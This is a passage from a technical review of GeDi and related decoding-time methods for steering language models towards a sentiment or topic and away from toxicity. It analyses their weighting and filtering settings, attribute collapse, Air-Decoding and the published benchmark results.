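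The right weight also depends on how many candidate tokens GeDi can reweight. With GPT-3, it could reweight only the 100 most likely tokens, and Krause and colleagues gave this as their reason for tripling the weight. This limit also makes a large weight safer, because even the worst of those 100 tokens is usually less damaging than the worst of 50,000.

### Testing each control separately

Krause and colleagues tested what weighting and filtering each contribute by running GeDi with both, with weighting alone (ρ = 0), and with filtering alone (ω = 0). They adjusted the remaining setting each time until perplexity was about the same, so the results compare attribute control at similar fluency, at least as measured by perplexity. They used a separate classifier to evaluate the outputs.

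| Controls | Sentiment: label fidelity | Sentiment: perplexity | Toxicity: share judged toxic | Toxicity: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting and filter | 96% (ω = 20, ρ = 0.7) | 13.5 | 8% (ω = 30, ρ = 0.8) | 10.9 |
| Weighting alone | 86% (ω = 600) | 13.6 | 13% (ω = 150) | 10.8 |
| Filter alone | 95% (ρ = 0.7) | 13.3 | 24% (ρ = 0.85) | 10.7 |

For sentiment, the filter produces nearly all of the steering effect. Adding a weight of 20 to it raised label fidelity by one percentage point, while weighting alone reached only 86% with a weight thirty times as large. Weighting loses most of its effect over the course of a passage, while the filter stays effective. This probably explains much of the difference, since a passage needs a consistent tone from beginning to end.

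For toxicity, by contrast, weighting alone did better than the filter alone. One likely reason is that toxicity often depends on a few words with very large log-likelihood ratios. Weighting penalises a word more the larger its ratio, whereas the filter uses only its rank. The prompts in this test were also chosen because GPT-2 tends to continue them with toxic text. When the base model puts most of its probability on an offensive word, the filter can't remove that word unless weighting has first reduced its probability.

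The test used 100 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 24%, but it could explain the gap between 8% and 13%. The toxicity classifier was also trained on the same collection of comments as the guide, so it may have missed some of the same toxic text. Human annotators judged 27% of GeDi's outputs toxic on these prompts at the same settings. Krause and colleagues conclude only that combining the controls seems slightly better for toxicity and may be more robust where one of them works poorly.

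The small LSTM guide also used both controls, with ρ = 0.8 and ω = 30 in both tests. These settings are at least as strong as GeDi's, so lower settings don't explain why the LSTM guide steered less strongly.

### A guide that ended texts too early

Steering can also fail while the text stays fluent. GeDi scores the token that ends a text like any other candidate. While working on the preprint, Krause and colleagues found that one toxicity guide made texts end early. A text that stops after a few words has little chance to become toxic, so these outputs would count as successes if judged only by toxicity.

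Their remedy was to add a bias of 2 to the guide's log-odds for the clean class. To see why this helps, suppose that, after the adjustments for length and scale, the log-odds are 0 for an ordinary word, 0.2 for the end token and −2 for an insult.

| Candidate | Class probability without bias | Class probability with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| End of text | 0.55 | 0.90 |
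| Insult | 0.12 | 0.50 |

At ω = 30, steering without the bias makes the end token 17 times as likely relative to the ordinary word. With the bias, the factor is only 1.9, because both class probabilities are close to 1 and so differ little. The insult's odds still fall by a factor of about 24 million. The bias therefore removes most of the advantage of tokens that are slightly less toxic than average and keeps most of the penalty on toxic ones.

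Krause and colleagues also raised the threshold τ to 0.97. The bias increases every class probability, so the old threshold would have exempted many more tokens from the filter. With a bias of 2, a threshold of 0.97 is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.81 without the bias.

### Attribute collapse

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong and colleagues report that when the weight exceeds a critical value, the text rapidly loses fluency and soon becomes unusable, although a classifier still detects the attribute in it. They call this attribute collapse and explain it by an imbalance in the class probabilities, where words that express the attribute score far higher than the ordinary words a fluent sentence also needs.

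In the paper's example with the opening "The painting", a weight of 1 favours "good" over "of" by a factor of only 2.4, but the factor grows exponentially with the weight. Suppose that the base model gives "of" a probability of 0.3 and "good" a probability of 0.00001, so that "of" is 30,000 times as likely. "Good" becomes the more likely word when 2.4^ω exceeds 30,000, at a weight ω of about 12. Every pair of words has such a critical weight. As the weight rises, it passes the critical value for more pairs, and the base model loses its influence over grammar.

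GeDi's division by length raises the critical value as the text grows. For the same two words, with neutral text before them, it is:

| Position t | Critical weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 33 |
| 10 | 77 |
| 40 | 296 |

By this calculation, "good" wins only at the first three positions when ω = 30, but at the first 21 when ω = 160. Bad text can also lead to more bad text, because the base model continues whatever is already there. Given the opening "Once upon a time" and a positive target, GeDi at ω = 160 produced a string of names and fragments that included "Graceland blues Graceland blues". With a negative target, it repeated "worse" between pieces of words such as "imbaferraining".

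Top-k and top-p sampling don't prevent this because they act on the steered probabilities. A top-k cut at 200 keeps any token that steering has pushed into the top 200. Cutting the base model's list before steering, which was unavoidable with GPT-3, would exclude such tokens.

Zhong and colleagues compared GeDi with their own method, Air-Decoding, using the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 as the base model. For sentiment, they generated 50 positive and 50 negative texts from each of 15 short openings, with each text 50 tokens long. Accuracy here means label fidelity. Three annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5.

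| Task and method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GeDi | 94.23% | 169.86 | 2.60 |
| Sentiment, Air-Decoding | 96.82% | 26.66 | 3.96 |
| Topic, GeDi | 94.27% | 104.46 | 2.42 |
| Topic, Air-Decoding | 97.21% | 31.18 | 3.87 |

The annotators' ratings agree with the perplexities, so the difference in fluency is real. But the comparison tested GeDi under difficult conditions. Its sentiment weight was 160, more than five times the value in the original experiments, and Zhong and colleagues don't list the filter among its settings. The openings were only a few words long and the outputs were short, so nearly all the text fell where GeDi steers hardest. In the original sentiment test, which used a larger base model and much longer openings, GeDi had a label fidelity of 96% or more and perplexities from 12.8 to 26.7.

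A large weight doesn't always cause a collapse, either. In the ablation with weighting alone, a weight of 600 gave a perplexity of 13.6. The length of the openings may explain the difference, if they count towards t. The ablation would then have started at about t = 36, where a weight of 600 has a pull of about 8, compared with about 27 for a weight of 160 after a two-word opening. If the openings don't count, the weight of 600 had the stronger pull at every step, and its low perplexity is hard to explain.

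An independent test suggests that GeDi's fluency problem isn't limited to extreme weights. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran GeDi and other systems on about 7,200 prompts from four collections, using the settings from each system's original paper. GeDi's control score, averaged over three classifiers, was 91.2% for sentiment, with a perplexity of 98.9, and 84.0% for topic, with a perplexity of 112.4. Those perplexities are several times those that Krause and colleagues reported, although the prompts and scoring were different.

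Perplexity can understate fluency because it penalises uncommon words, so Lorandi and Belz also used SLOR, a measure that corrects for how common each word is. Using SLOR changed the ranking of prompted chat models a great deal, but GeDi came fifth of the seven purpose-built sentiment systems on both measures. GeDi's original settings therefore give strong control of sentiment but only middling fluency across a wide range of prompts.

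### How Air-Decoding changes the class probability

Air-Decoding keeps GeDi's main formula. Its guide is GPT-2 with unchanged weights and, for each class, a trained prefix (a short sequence of vectors placed before the text). Zhong and colleagues trained each sentiment prefix on 5,000 film reviews.

The remedy for collapse is one extra step, which they call reconstruction. Before applying Bayes' rule, they replace every probability p from the guide with

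p̃ = −1 / ln p

For "good", the probabilities 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.434 and 0.217, so the class probability is 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.217) = 0.667. For "of", 0.03 and 0.05 become 0.285 and 0.334, and the class probability is 0.461. "Good" still scores higher, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.4.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the benefit to this smaller gap, but the numbers don't fully support this explanation. For this pair of words, reconstruction has the same effect as dividing the weight by 2.4, so it raises the critical weight from about 12 to about 28. Air-Decoding uses a weight of 140 for sentiment. At that weight, the reconstructed scores still favour "good" over "of" by a factor of about 3 × 10²², and no plausible preference for grammar in the base model would outweigh that. The guide's probabilities in the example are also unrealistic, because a trained language model would give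 "good" far less than 10% after "The painting", whichever prefix it had.

The formula has another effect that may matter more. Write a for −ln G(v | text, c) and b for −ln G(v | text, c̄). Each is a measure of how surprising the token is under one of the classes. For the first generated token, the reconstructed class probability is then

b / (a + b)

The odds are b/a, or 1 + Δ/a, because Δ = b − a. A given log-likelihood ratio therefore counts for less when the token is surprising to begin with. Compare "good" with a rare word of praise that is also ten times as likely in positive text:

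| Next word | Probability in positive text | Probability in negative text | Ordinary class probability | Reconstructed class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| rare word of praise | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.909 | 0.538 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.461 |

The ordinary class probability is the same for "good" and the rare word. After reconstruction, "good" scores well above the rare word, and at a weight of 140 the difference becomes a factor of about 10¹³. Collapsed texts are full of rare names and fragments, and reconstruction reduces the advantage of these tokens most. Since the guide is itself a version of GPT-2, a token that is likely under the guide is usually plausible under the base model too, so the class probability carries some information about fluency.

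One of Zhong and colleagues' tests fits this account. At each step they made three lists of the 200 highest-ranked tokens, using the base model, the class probability and the final steered distribution. At large weights with reconstruction, about 10% of the tokens on the steered list were also on both other lists, meaning they suited both the context and the attribute, compared with about 1% without reconstruction. Reconstruction therefore keeps such tokens available, though the test can't separate its effect on rare words from the effect of a smaller gap in general.

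The weight's effect on fluency depends on the quality of the guide as well as the formula. Even with reconstruction, perplexity kept rising with the weight when there were fewer than 500 training examples for each prefix, but it stayed stable with more than 1,000. For toxicity, leaving out reconstruction made the text less toxic but also less fluent, as a larger weight would. Leaving it out hurt fluency less for topics than for sentiment, and Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the news data are better balanced.

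The comparison of Air-Decoding with and without reconstruction also tests a slightly different method from GeDi. Neither version divides by the length of the text, so steering almost stops once a text is clearly positive. This may help keep Air-Decoding fluent at a weight of 140, but it doesn't explain the benefit of reconstruction, because steering almost stops without reconstruction too.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't investigated the fundamental reasons why reconstruction prevents collapse, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The evidence that it works on GPT-2 is good, with human ratings and perplexity in agreement on both sentiment and topic. A useful test would compare reconstruction with an ordinary class probability at a smaller weight, matched for accuracy, and with one that excludes tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability.

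### Weights that change along the text

A single weight can overwhelm the base model at the start of a text and may have little effect by the end. CAT-PAW (Gu et al., 2022) instead varies the weight, using a small regulator that strengthens or weakens control at each position. Lorandi and Belz write that the regulator compares the base model's token predictions with those for the attribute and adjusts the difference.

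In their tests, this brought little benefit. CAT-PAW achieved 61.1% control of sentiment with a perplexity of 128.8, so it was less accurate and less fluent than GeDi. For topics, its perplexity was only 19.5, but its control was 62.0%, compared with GeDi's 84.0%. Even this comparison favors CAT-PAW, because it had a counterpart for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for all the systems. CAT-PAW used a smaller base model than GeDi. Zhong and colleagues likewise say that the regulator works poorly when control has to be strong.

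Control can also weaken in longer texts when the method does not divide by length. *LaPA²* (2025) tests Air-Decoding at several text lengths. As the texts grew longer, Air-Decoding's accuracy fell from 96.1% at 64 tokens to 89.1% for sentiment, and from 96.2% to 81.2% for topics. Perplexity for sentiment improved from 27.0 to 21.7 over the same range, so the longer texts were more predictable but showed the intended attribute less often.

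*LaPA²* remedies this by increasing the model's attention to the prefix and the prompt by an amount that takes length into account. This changes how strongly the guide responds to the class, whereas CAT-PAW changes how much weight that response receives. At 64 tokens, *LaPA²* raised Air-Decoding's sentiment accuracy from 96.1% to 97.7% and its perplexity from 27.0 to 36.6. It raised the accuracy of two other prefix-based methods by 2 and 5 percentage points, and the perplexity of each by about 10.

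## Sentiment and topic: guides trained on reviews and news, applied to other text

Labelled data rarely match the text that someone wants to steer. Film reviews are an easy source of positive and negative examples because they come with ratings, but a guide trained on them is much more useful if it can also set the tone of a novel or a news report. Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of book chapters. They also tested whether a guide trained on news could steer towards topics missing from its training data.

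### Book chapters and a guide trained on film reviews

Krause and colleagues trained the sentiment guide on IMDb, which *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022) describes as 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative film reviews. The base model was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The prompts were the openings of 50 book chapters, each cut at the first word break after 150 characters.

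The GeDi paper compares GeDi with PPLM, CTRL, and the guide writing the text itself. Each system wrote a positive and a negative continuation of every opening, and GPT-2 also continued the openings without steering. Three crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 for how positive it was, how much it resembled a book, and how fluent it was. They also marked whether it looked like a film review or an Amazon review.

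PPLM's classifier was trained on a different set of film-review sentences, because Krause and colleagues got weaker results training it on IMDb. They also retuned PPLM's step size for the larger GPT-2. CTRL used its codes for one-star and five-star Amazon reviews.

| System | Positivity | Book-like | Fluency | Label fidelity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, greedy | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.35 | – | 10.4 |
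| GPT-2, top-p | 2.89 | 4.45 | 4.16 | – | 13.8 |
| **Positive target** | | | | | |
| GeDi, greedy | 3.73 | 4.18 | 4.43 | 96% | 12.8 |
| GeDi, top-p | 3.82 | 4.17 | 4.35 | 100% | 17.3 |
| PPLM, greedy | 3.70 | 4.31 | 4.37 | 76% | 14.0 |
| PPLM, top-p | 3.47 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 66% | 21.4 |
| Guide writing directly, greedy | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.83 | 62% | 14.7 |
| CTRL, greedy | 2.85 | 3.76 | 3.99 | 48% | 9.7 |
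| **Negative target** | | | | | |
| GeDi, greedy | 2.15 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 96% | 14.2 |
| GeDi, top-p | 2.04 | 4.01 | 3.88 | 98% | 26.7 |
| PPLM, greedy | 2.57 | 4.31 | 4.21 | 78% | 15.8 |
| PPLM, top-p | 2.56 | 4.15 | 4.03 | 62% | 32.3 |
| Guide writing directly, greedy | 2.30 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 76% | 14.3 |
| CTRL, greedy | 2.87 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 48% | 9.7 |

With greedy decoding, GeDi's positive and negative texts were 1.58 points apart in positivity, compared with 1.13 for PPLM. With top-p sampling, the gap was 1.78 for GeDi and 0.91 for PPLM. The two methods did not differ significantly on positive text with greedy decoding (p = 0.99). GeDi had a significantly stronger effect on positive text with top-p sampling (p = 0.01) and on negative text with both greedy decoding (p = 0.005) and top-p sampling (the paper gives p = 0.005 in one place and 0.0005 in another).

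GeDi's lead looks larger when measured by label fidelity than by readers' ratings. On positive text under greedy decoding, readers rated GeDi and PPLM almost identically, but the classifier labelled 96% of GeDi's text positive and 76% of PPLM's. The human ratings are the better evidence here, because the classifier was trained on sentences from film reviews and so was also applied outside its domain when it labelled fiction.

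### The same model as writer and as guide

Readers thought 61% of the outputs resembled film reviews when the guide wrote the text itself, compared with less than 5% when it steered GPT-2. The guide had the same weights and the same openings in both cases, so its training data alone can't explain the resemblance.

One opening comes from a science fiction story in which a man called Simmons hears something strange in another man's voice. With the negative code, the guide continued the scene for a sentence or two, then summarised a plot about a plane crash and ended with "this movie is so bad it's good!" CTRL continued the story for longer, adding time travel and a lost memory, before it switched to a review of the book with a rating of 4.0. Readers thought 27% of CTRL's texts looked like Amazon reviews.

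The negative texts the guide generated by itself were about as negative as GeDi's (2.30 and 2.15, p = 0.46), but they scored 2.70 for book-likeness, compared with 4.21 for GeDi. Using the guide to steer the larger model therefore kept the tone the guide had learned, without most of the review-like writing.

Two things changed between these conditions: GPT-2 generated the text, and the class probabilities came from comparing the positive code with the negative one. That comparison cancels the preference for words such as "cinematic" that are common in all film reviews. But none of the systems multiplied GPT-2's probabilities by those from a single code, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the comparison rather than from generating with GPT-2.

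CTRL's problem was different: its sentiment codes barely affected fiction. When the opening was the scene with Tracy and her visitors, it wrote exactly the same passage for both codes. If that had happened with every opening, its two label fidelities would add up to 100%; they add up to 96%. The passage also repeats itself ("It wasn't my fault. It wasn't my fault."), which helps explain why CTRL had the lowest perplexity in the table but not the highest fluency.

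Krause and colleagues also tried a prompt that combined CTRL's codes for books and ratings, but the positive and negative texts were usually identical for several sentences. According to *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), codes that CTRL wasn't trained on give very poor text.

GeDi's texts were still rated slightly less book-like than unsteered ones (4.01 to 4.21, compared with 4.45), and the difference was statistically significant in every setting except positive text with greedy decoding. The blog post by Krause and colleagues describes GeDi's text as rated equally book-like, which slightly overstates the result in the conference paper. The drop probably isn't specific to a guide trained on film reviews, since PPLM's ratings were also below GPT-2's and didn't differ significantly from GeDi's.

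### Negative text cost more fluency

Text that GeDi steered towards a positive tone was rated slightly more fluent than text from unsteered GPT-2 with both decoding rules, though neither difference was significant. With negative steering and top-p sampling, 98% of the texts had the intended label, but fluency fell from 4.16 to 3.88 and perplexity rose from 13.8 to 26.7. The fall in fluency narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but a similar fall under greedy decoding, from 4.35 to 4.06, was significant (p = 0.01).

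GeDi's negative continuation of the Tracy scene shows the kind of text readers were judging. Tracy makes herself a sandwich and snaps at her visitors through a headset, then bites into the sandwich with a huff that the narrator compares to someone using a toothbrush as an axe. The tone is negative, as intended, and most of the sentences are grammatical, but the events don't fit together very well.

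PPLM lost a similar amount of fluency but controlled sentiment less well. With top-p sampling, its negative texts had a perplexity of 32.3 and a label fidelity of 62%, and their fluency didn't differ significantly from that of GeDi's. It isn't clear why negative text was less fluent than positive text. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2's own text was slightly positive, so GeDi had to move it further to make it negative. But with top-p sampling, GeDi moved the text slightly further in the positive direction, and the positive text was still more fluent.

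### Sentiment in later tests

Fifty openings are a small sample, and all came from books. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested GeDi on the 35 short openings used in the original PPLM experiments. Its label fidelity was 93.9% for negative text and 70.7% for positive text. Lorandi and Belz found a similar imbalance on all four of their prompt collections, which include image captions and short stories. GeDi's scores were almost perfect for negative sentiment but lower and more variable for positive sentiment.

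Part of this imbalance may come from the classifiers. GeDi's overall score of 91.2% in Lorandi and Belz's comparison averages three classifiers' scores of 97.6%, 95.0% and 81.0%. The lowest score is from a classifier trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, the same kind that Gu and colleagues used. Lorandi and Belz tested theirs on labelled Yelp reviews and found 98% precision but 73% recall. If these figures refer to the positive class, as is usual, the classifier rarely labels a negative review as positive but misses about a quarter of the positive ones.

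This could make a big difference to GeDi's results. If nearly all its negative texts passed, an overall score of 81% means that only about 62% of its positive texts passed, while a score of 97.6% means that about 95% did. But a strict classifier can't be the whole explanation, because several other systems scored around 90% on it. GeDi's positive texts may be only mildly positive, so classifiers with different thresholds would disagree about them.

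### Steering towards news topics

For topics, Krause and colleagues used AG News, a dataset of 120,000 news articles in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. They trained four guides, each with a different class left out of its training data. The prompts were the first 30 or so characters of news stories, and a classifier trained on all four classes labelled the generated text. Each figure for a topic included in training is an average over the three guides trained on it.

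| Topic | Unsteered GPT-2 | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic held out | Guide writing directly, in training | Guide writing directly, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% | 53% | 28% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% | 49% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% | 35% | 10% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% | 59% | 50% |

The classifier assigned 68% of GPT-2's unsteered texts to Science (first column), so GeDi's 84% is a gain of only 16 percentage points. The 62% for Sports is a gain of 56 points, which is much stronger evidence that GeDi can steer towards a topic missing from the guide's training data. For Sports and Business, the held-out guides gained nearly two-thirds as much as the trained ones. For World, they gained 8 points, compared with 50 for the trained guide.

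As with sentiment, the small model worked better for guiding the large model than for generating text itself. When it generated text directly about a held-out topic, it reached only 12% for Sports and 10% for Business.

This experiment involves less transfer between kinds of text than the one with book chapters, because both the prompts and the training data were news. The tests by Lorandi and Belz require more transfer. GeDi did well in them on all four topics and all four prompt collections, while most other systems had trouble with the World and Business topics.

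### Why some unseen topics work

Krause and colleagues attribute GeDi's success with unseen topics to the word representations the guide inherited from GPT-2, and they cite an earlier result about classifiers as support. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on AG News with one class missing. Both represented the class names, including the missing one, with fixed word vectors.

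One model was an ordinary classifier, which never assigned an article to the missing class. The other was a class-conditional language model that classified with Bayes' rule, as GeDi's guide does. Its assignments to the missing class were usually right, but at first it found only about 1% of the articles that belonged there. Yogatama and colleagues then added the articles it had assigned to that class to its training data and retrained it. The retrained model found 83% of the Sports articles, 78% of World, 60% of Business and 54% of Science.

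These results support the explanation only in part. They show that a model of this type can get some information from a class name, but most of the success came after the model had trained on examples of the missing class, which GeDi's guide never did. That may also be why World was easy for Yogatama and colleagues and hard for GeDi. The word "sports" is closely associated with teams, matches and scores, but "world" has many uses, and little about it suggests foreign politics and armed conflict, which is what it means in this dataset. GeDi's guide had only the word, whereas a model trained on a few correctly chosen articles would learn that meaning from them.

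If this is right, GeDi should work best with unseen topics that have a specific name and a distinctive vocabulary. The published samples fit this, though they are only examples. With a guide trained on science, sports and business, Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 from the opening "In a shocking finding" towards three new topics:

- **Space:** NASA announces a mysterious object orbiting Proxima Centauri.
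- **Fire:** Police investigate a plot to set fire crews alight.
- **History:** Newly found documents reveal that Richard II descended from Henry VIII, who was in fact born almost a century after Richard's death.

The last sample is clearly about history, but almost everything in it is false. A topic guide changes what the base model writes about but does not make the text more accurate.

All three samples begin with the same four words. In the 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues found that long prompts weaken the steering. A long prompt has usually established a subject, and the base model gives high probability to words that continue it. If the prompt counts towards the length of the text, dividing by that length weakens the steering further. The experiment with held-out topics used prompts of only about seven tokens, so its results probably overstate how well GeDi could redirect a text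 several paragraphs long.

### Instructions, and several attributes at once

Krause and colleagues also saw an advantage over prompting. An instruction such as "Write an article about sports:" makes GPT-3 write an article, while GeDi can change the topic of any kind of text. This advantage matters less now that users can specify both topic and format in an instruction.

Lorandi and Belz compared GeDi with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Given a plain instruction, Llama 2 produced the intended sentiment in 90.7% of its texts, about the same as GeDi, and wrote more fluently. It produced the intended topic in 55.6% of its texts, compared with 84.0% for GeDi. But GeDi had an advantage on topics because the three topic classifiers, like its guide, were trained on AG News. They could easily mislabel a story about a football match that doesn't read like a news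 report. The result is also weak evidence about current chat models, which are far more capable than Llama 2.

Gu and colleagues tested a harder task, in which each text had to have a given sentiment and a given topic and also be non-toxic. GeDi's label fidelity was 73.8% for topic and 76.1% for sentiment, down from an average of 82.3% when sentiment was the only target. PPLM scored lower on both, with 64.7% for sentiment and 63.5% for topic, but it also had a lower perplexity, 62.6 against GeDi's 116.6. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of control to interference between separately trained controllers. For example, a guide for World news may favour words about wars and disasters that a guide for positive sentiment makes less likely.

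## Toxicity in GPT-2 and GPT-3: the original experiments

Unlike sentiment and topic guides, which add a quality to a text, a toxicity guide has to keep one out. Salesforce had detoxification in mind when it argued that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model what not to write.

### The guide and the two base models

Krause and colleagues trained the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Dataset, whose "toxic" label covers profanity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. They used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, coded "dirty" and "clean" respectively. They acknowledge that toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, and a guide trained on such labels may share this bias.

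The guide steered two base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 is about 500 times the guide's size. It splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2, so the guide needed no retraining. Neither base model had been trained to decline abusive requests, as chat models are.

With GPT-3, GeDi could choose only among the 100 most likely tokens, because OpenAI's interface returned no others. The effect of this limit depends on how high toxic words rank. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Leashing the Inner Demons* by varying how many tokens a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 could sample from. With ordinary story prompts, top-p sampling became more toxic only once p passed 0.9, so the toxic words were mostly among the least likely tokens, which together held the last 10% of the probability. With very toxic prompts, the trend reversed because toxic words were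 now among the most likely.

Keeping only the 100 most likely candidates therefore removes some offensive words after an ordinary prompt but few after a toxic one. Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding for GPT-3, so the unsteered model always picked the most likely word and the cut did not affect it. In their tests, the cut could only make steering harder, by excluding harmless alternatives, which is why they used a steering weight of 90.

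### Scoring 5,000 prompts automatically

Krause and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts. The Perspective API rated 1,054 of them as toxic, with scores above 0.5. Each system generated ten continuations per prompt with top-p sampling, of which only the most toxic counted, and one with greedy decoding. The last two columns show the share of prompts whose counted continuation scored above 0.5.

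| System | Average score, toxic prompts | Average score, non-toxic prompts | Share toxic, toxic prompts | Share toxic, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top-p, worst of ten** | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| **Greedy, one continuation** | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
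| GPT-2 with GeDi | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Guide writing directly | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 with GeDi | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

On non-toxic prompts, GeDi cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in ten from 25% to 4%, while PPLM cut it to 15%. With greedy decoding, the two methods had almost the same rates, at 1% and 2%. The gap is probably wider with sampling because ten sampled continuations provide many chances to pick an unlikely word, which greedy decoding never does. GeDi's filter removes candidates with a low class probability before each word is sampled.

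As with film reviews, the guide worked better when it steered GPT-2 than when it generated text itself. Even with the "clean" code, 10% of its own continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic, twice the rate for plain GPT-2. Steering with the same guide reduced GPT-2's rate to 1%.

### Why toxic prompts resisted steering

With GeDi, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic output in ten samples fell only from 98% to 89%. Counting the worst of ten samples hides part of the improvement. If every sample had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would have fallen from 32% to 20%, a cut of more than a third. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it gives one output per prompt, but the share of toxic outputs still fell only from 79% to 67%. On non-toxic prompts, greedy decoding with GeDi removed about four-fifths of the toxic outputs.

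Toxic prompts make toxic continuations more likely. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large language model from Google, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. In *CMD* (2023), Tang, Zhou and colleagues tested this by masking the most toxic parts of prompts before giving them to GPT-2 and two newer models with about 7 billion parameters each. The continuations became much less toxic, which is good evidence that the toxic words in the prompts were causing the toxicity.

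Less toxic continuations are usually available. Xu, He and colleagues took GPT-2's ten most likely next tokens and favoured those to which a second GPT-2, trained on toxic text, gave a low probability. On the 5,000 most toxic prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 49 to 26 out of 100. Once the ten tokens are chosen, their method ignores the original GPT-2's probabilities, so it can reject an insult even when GPT-2 gives it a high probability. GeDi does use those probabilities, and at these settings its filter can't remove a token whose steered probability is above 0.8.

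A toxic prompt could also make the guide less useful. The guide processes the same abusive prompt after both codes, and a language model gives insults a higher probability when the earlier text is abusive. Suppose that after a harmless prompt the guide gives an insult a probability of 0.0001 under "clean" and 0.01 under "dirty", making it 100 times as likely in toxic text. After an abusive prompt, the two probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.06, a ratio of only 3, so GeDi would have much less evidence against the insult. The steering formula has an opposing effect, because GeDi steers somewhat harder when the earlier text counts against the wanted class.

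The text the guide generates on its own is consistent with this explanation. When conditioned on the "clean" code, it continued toxic prompts with toxic text 83% of the time, slightly more often than unsteered GPT-2. This evidence is indirect, because GeDi compares the two codes and never uses "clean" alone. A direct test would compare the guide's likelihood ratio for the same insult after harmless and abusive prompts, but Krause and colleagues don't report one.

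Dividing by text length is a less likely cause. It weakens steering after a long prompt, but every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts is half of a single sentence, so toxic and non-toxic prompts should be similar in length.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the problem. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM on the same collection of prompts, also counting the worst of ten continuations. The two sets of results nearly agree for non-toxic prompts but are far apart for toxic ones:

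| PPLM, worst of ten | Share toxic, toxic prompts | Share toxic, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Krause and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Unsteered GPT-2 shows a similar mismatch. Gehman and colleagues found toxic output on 88% of toxic prompts with 25 tries each, while Krause and colleagues found it on 98% with ten, although fewer tries should give a lower figure. Krause and colleagues would get this pattern if they had scored each prompt together with its continuation. A toxic prompt could then push the score above 0.5 even if the continuation were harmless, while a non-toxic prompt would make little difference. This is an inference, because the paper describes the scores as those of continuations. The two groups also used different sizes of GPT-2 and different PPLM settings.

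If the scores did include the prompts, the figure of 89% overstates how often GeDi failed. That would not explain all of the failures, though, because Xu, He and colleagues left the prompts out of their scoring and still found that PPLM reduced average toxicity on toxic prompts only from 49 to 46.

Tang and colleagues also ran GeDi on toxic prompts, but two of their results contradict each other. They report an average worst-case toxicity score of 0.64, but if only 3.5% of prompts led to a score above 0.5, as they also report, the average could be at most about 0.52. Perplexity over all their prompts rose from 41 to 200, so GeDi's text was much less predictable.

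Further training can change which words the base model is likely to produce after an abusive prompt. In *Let the Models Respond* (2023), which used 5,549 toxic prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reduced toxic replies in every model tested. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that steering at decoding time can't completely suppress what a model learned from toxic data, so they rewrite the data. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further on a rewritten collection of hate speech and tested it on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 42% to 18%, a large improvement that still leaves a good deal of toxicity. The original model had already learned from toxic web text before this training.

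### People judge 100 trigger prompts

Krause and colleagues also looked for harmless prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. They started with prompts that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on the Perspective API and that a second classifier, trained on the Jigsaw comments, also rated as non-toxic. They generated 32 continuations of each with GPT-2 and kept the 100 prompts whose continuations the second classifier rated most toxic on average.

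Three crowd workers judged whether each system's continuation of each prompt was toxic and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. A continuation counted as toxic if at least two of them said it was.

| System | Judged toxic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-p** | | |
| GPT-2 | 49% | 4.10 |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 16% | 4.07 |
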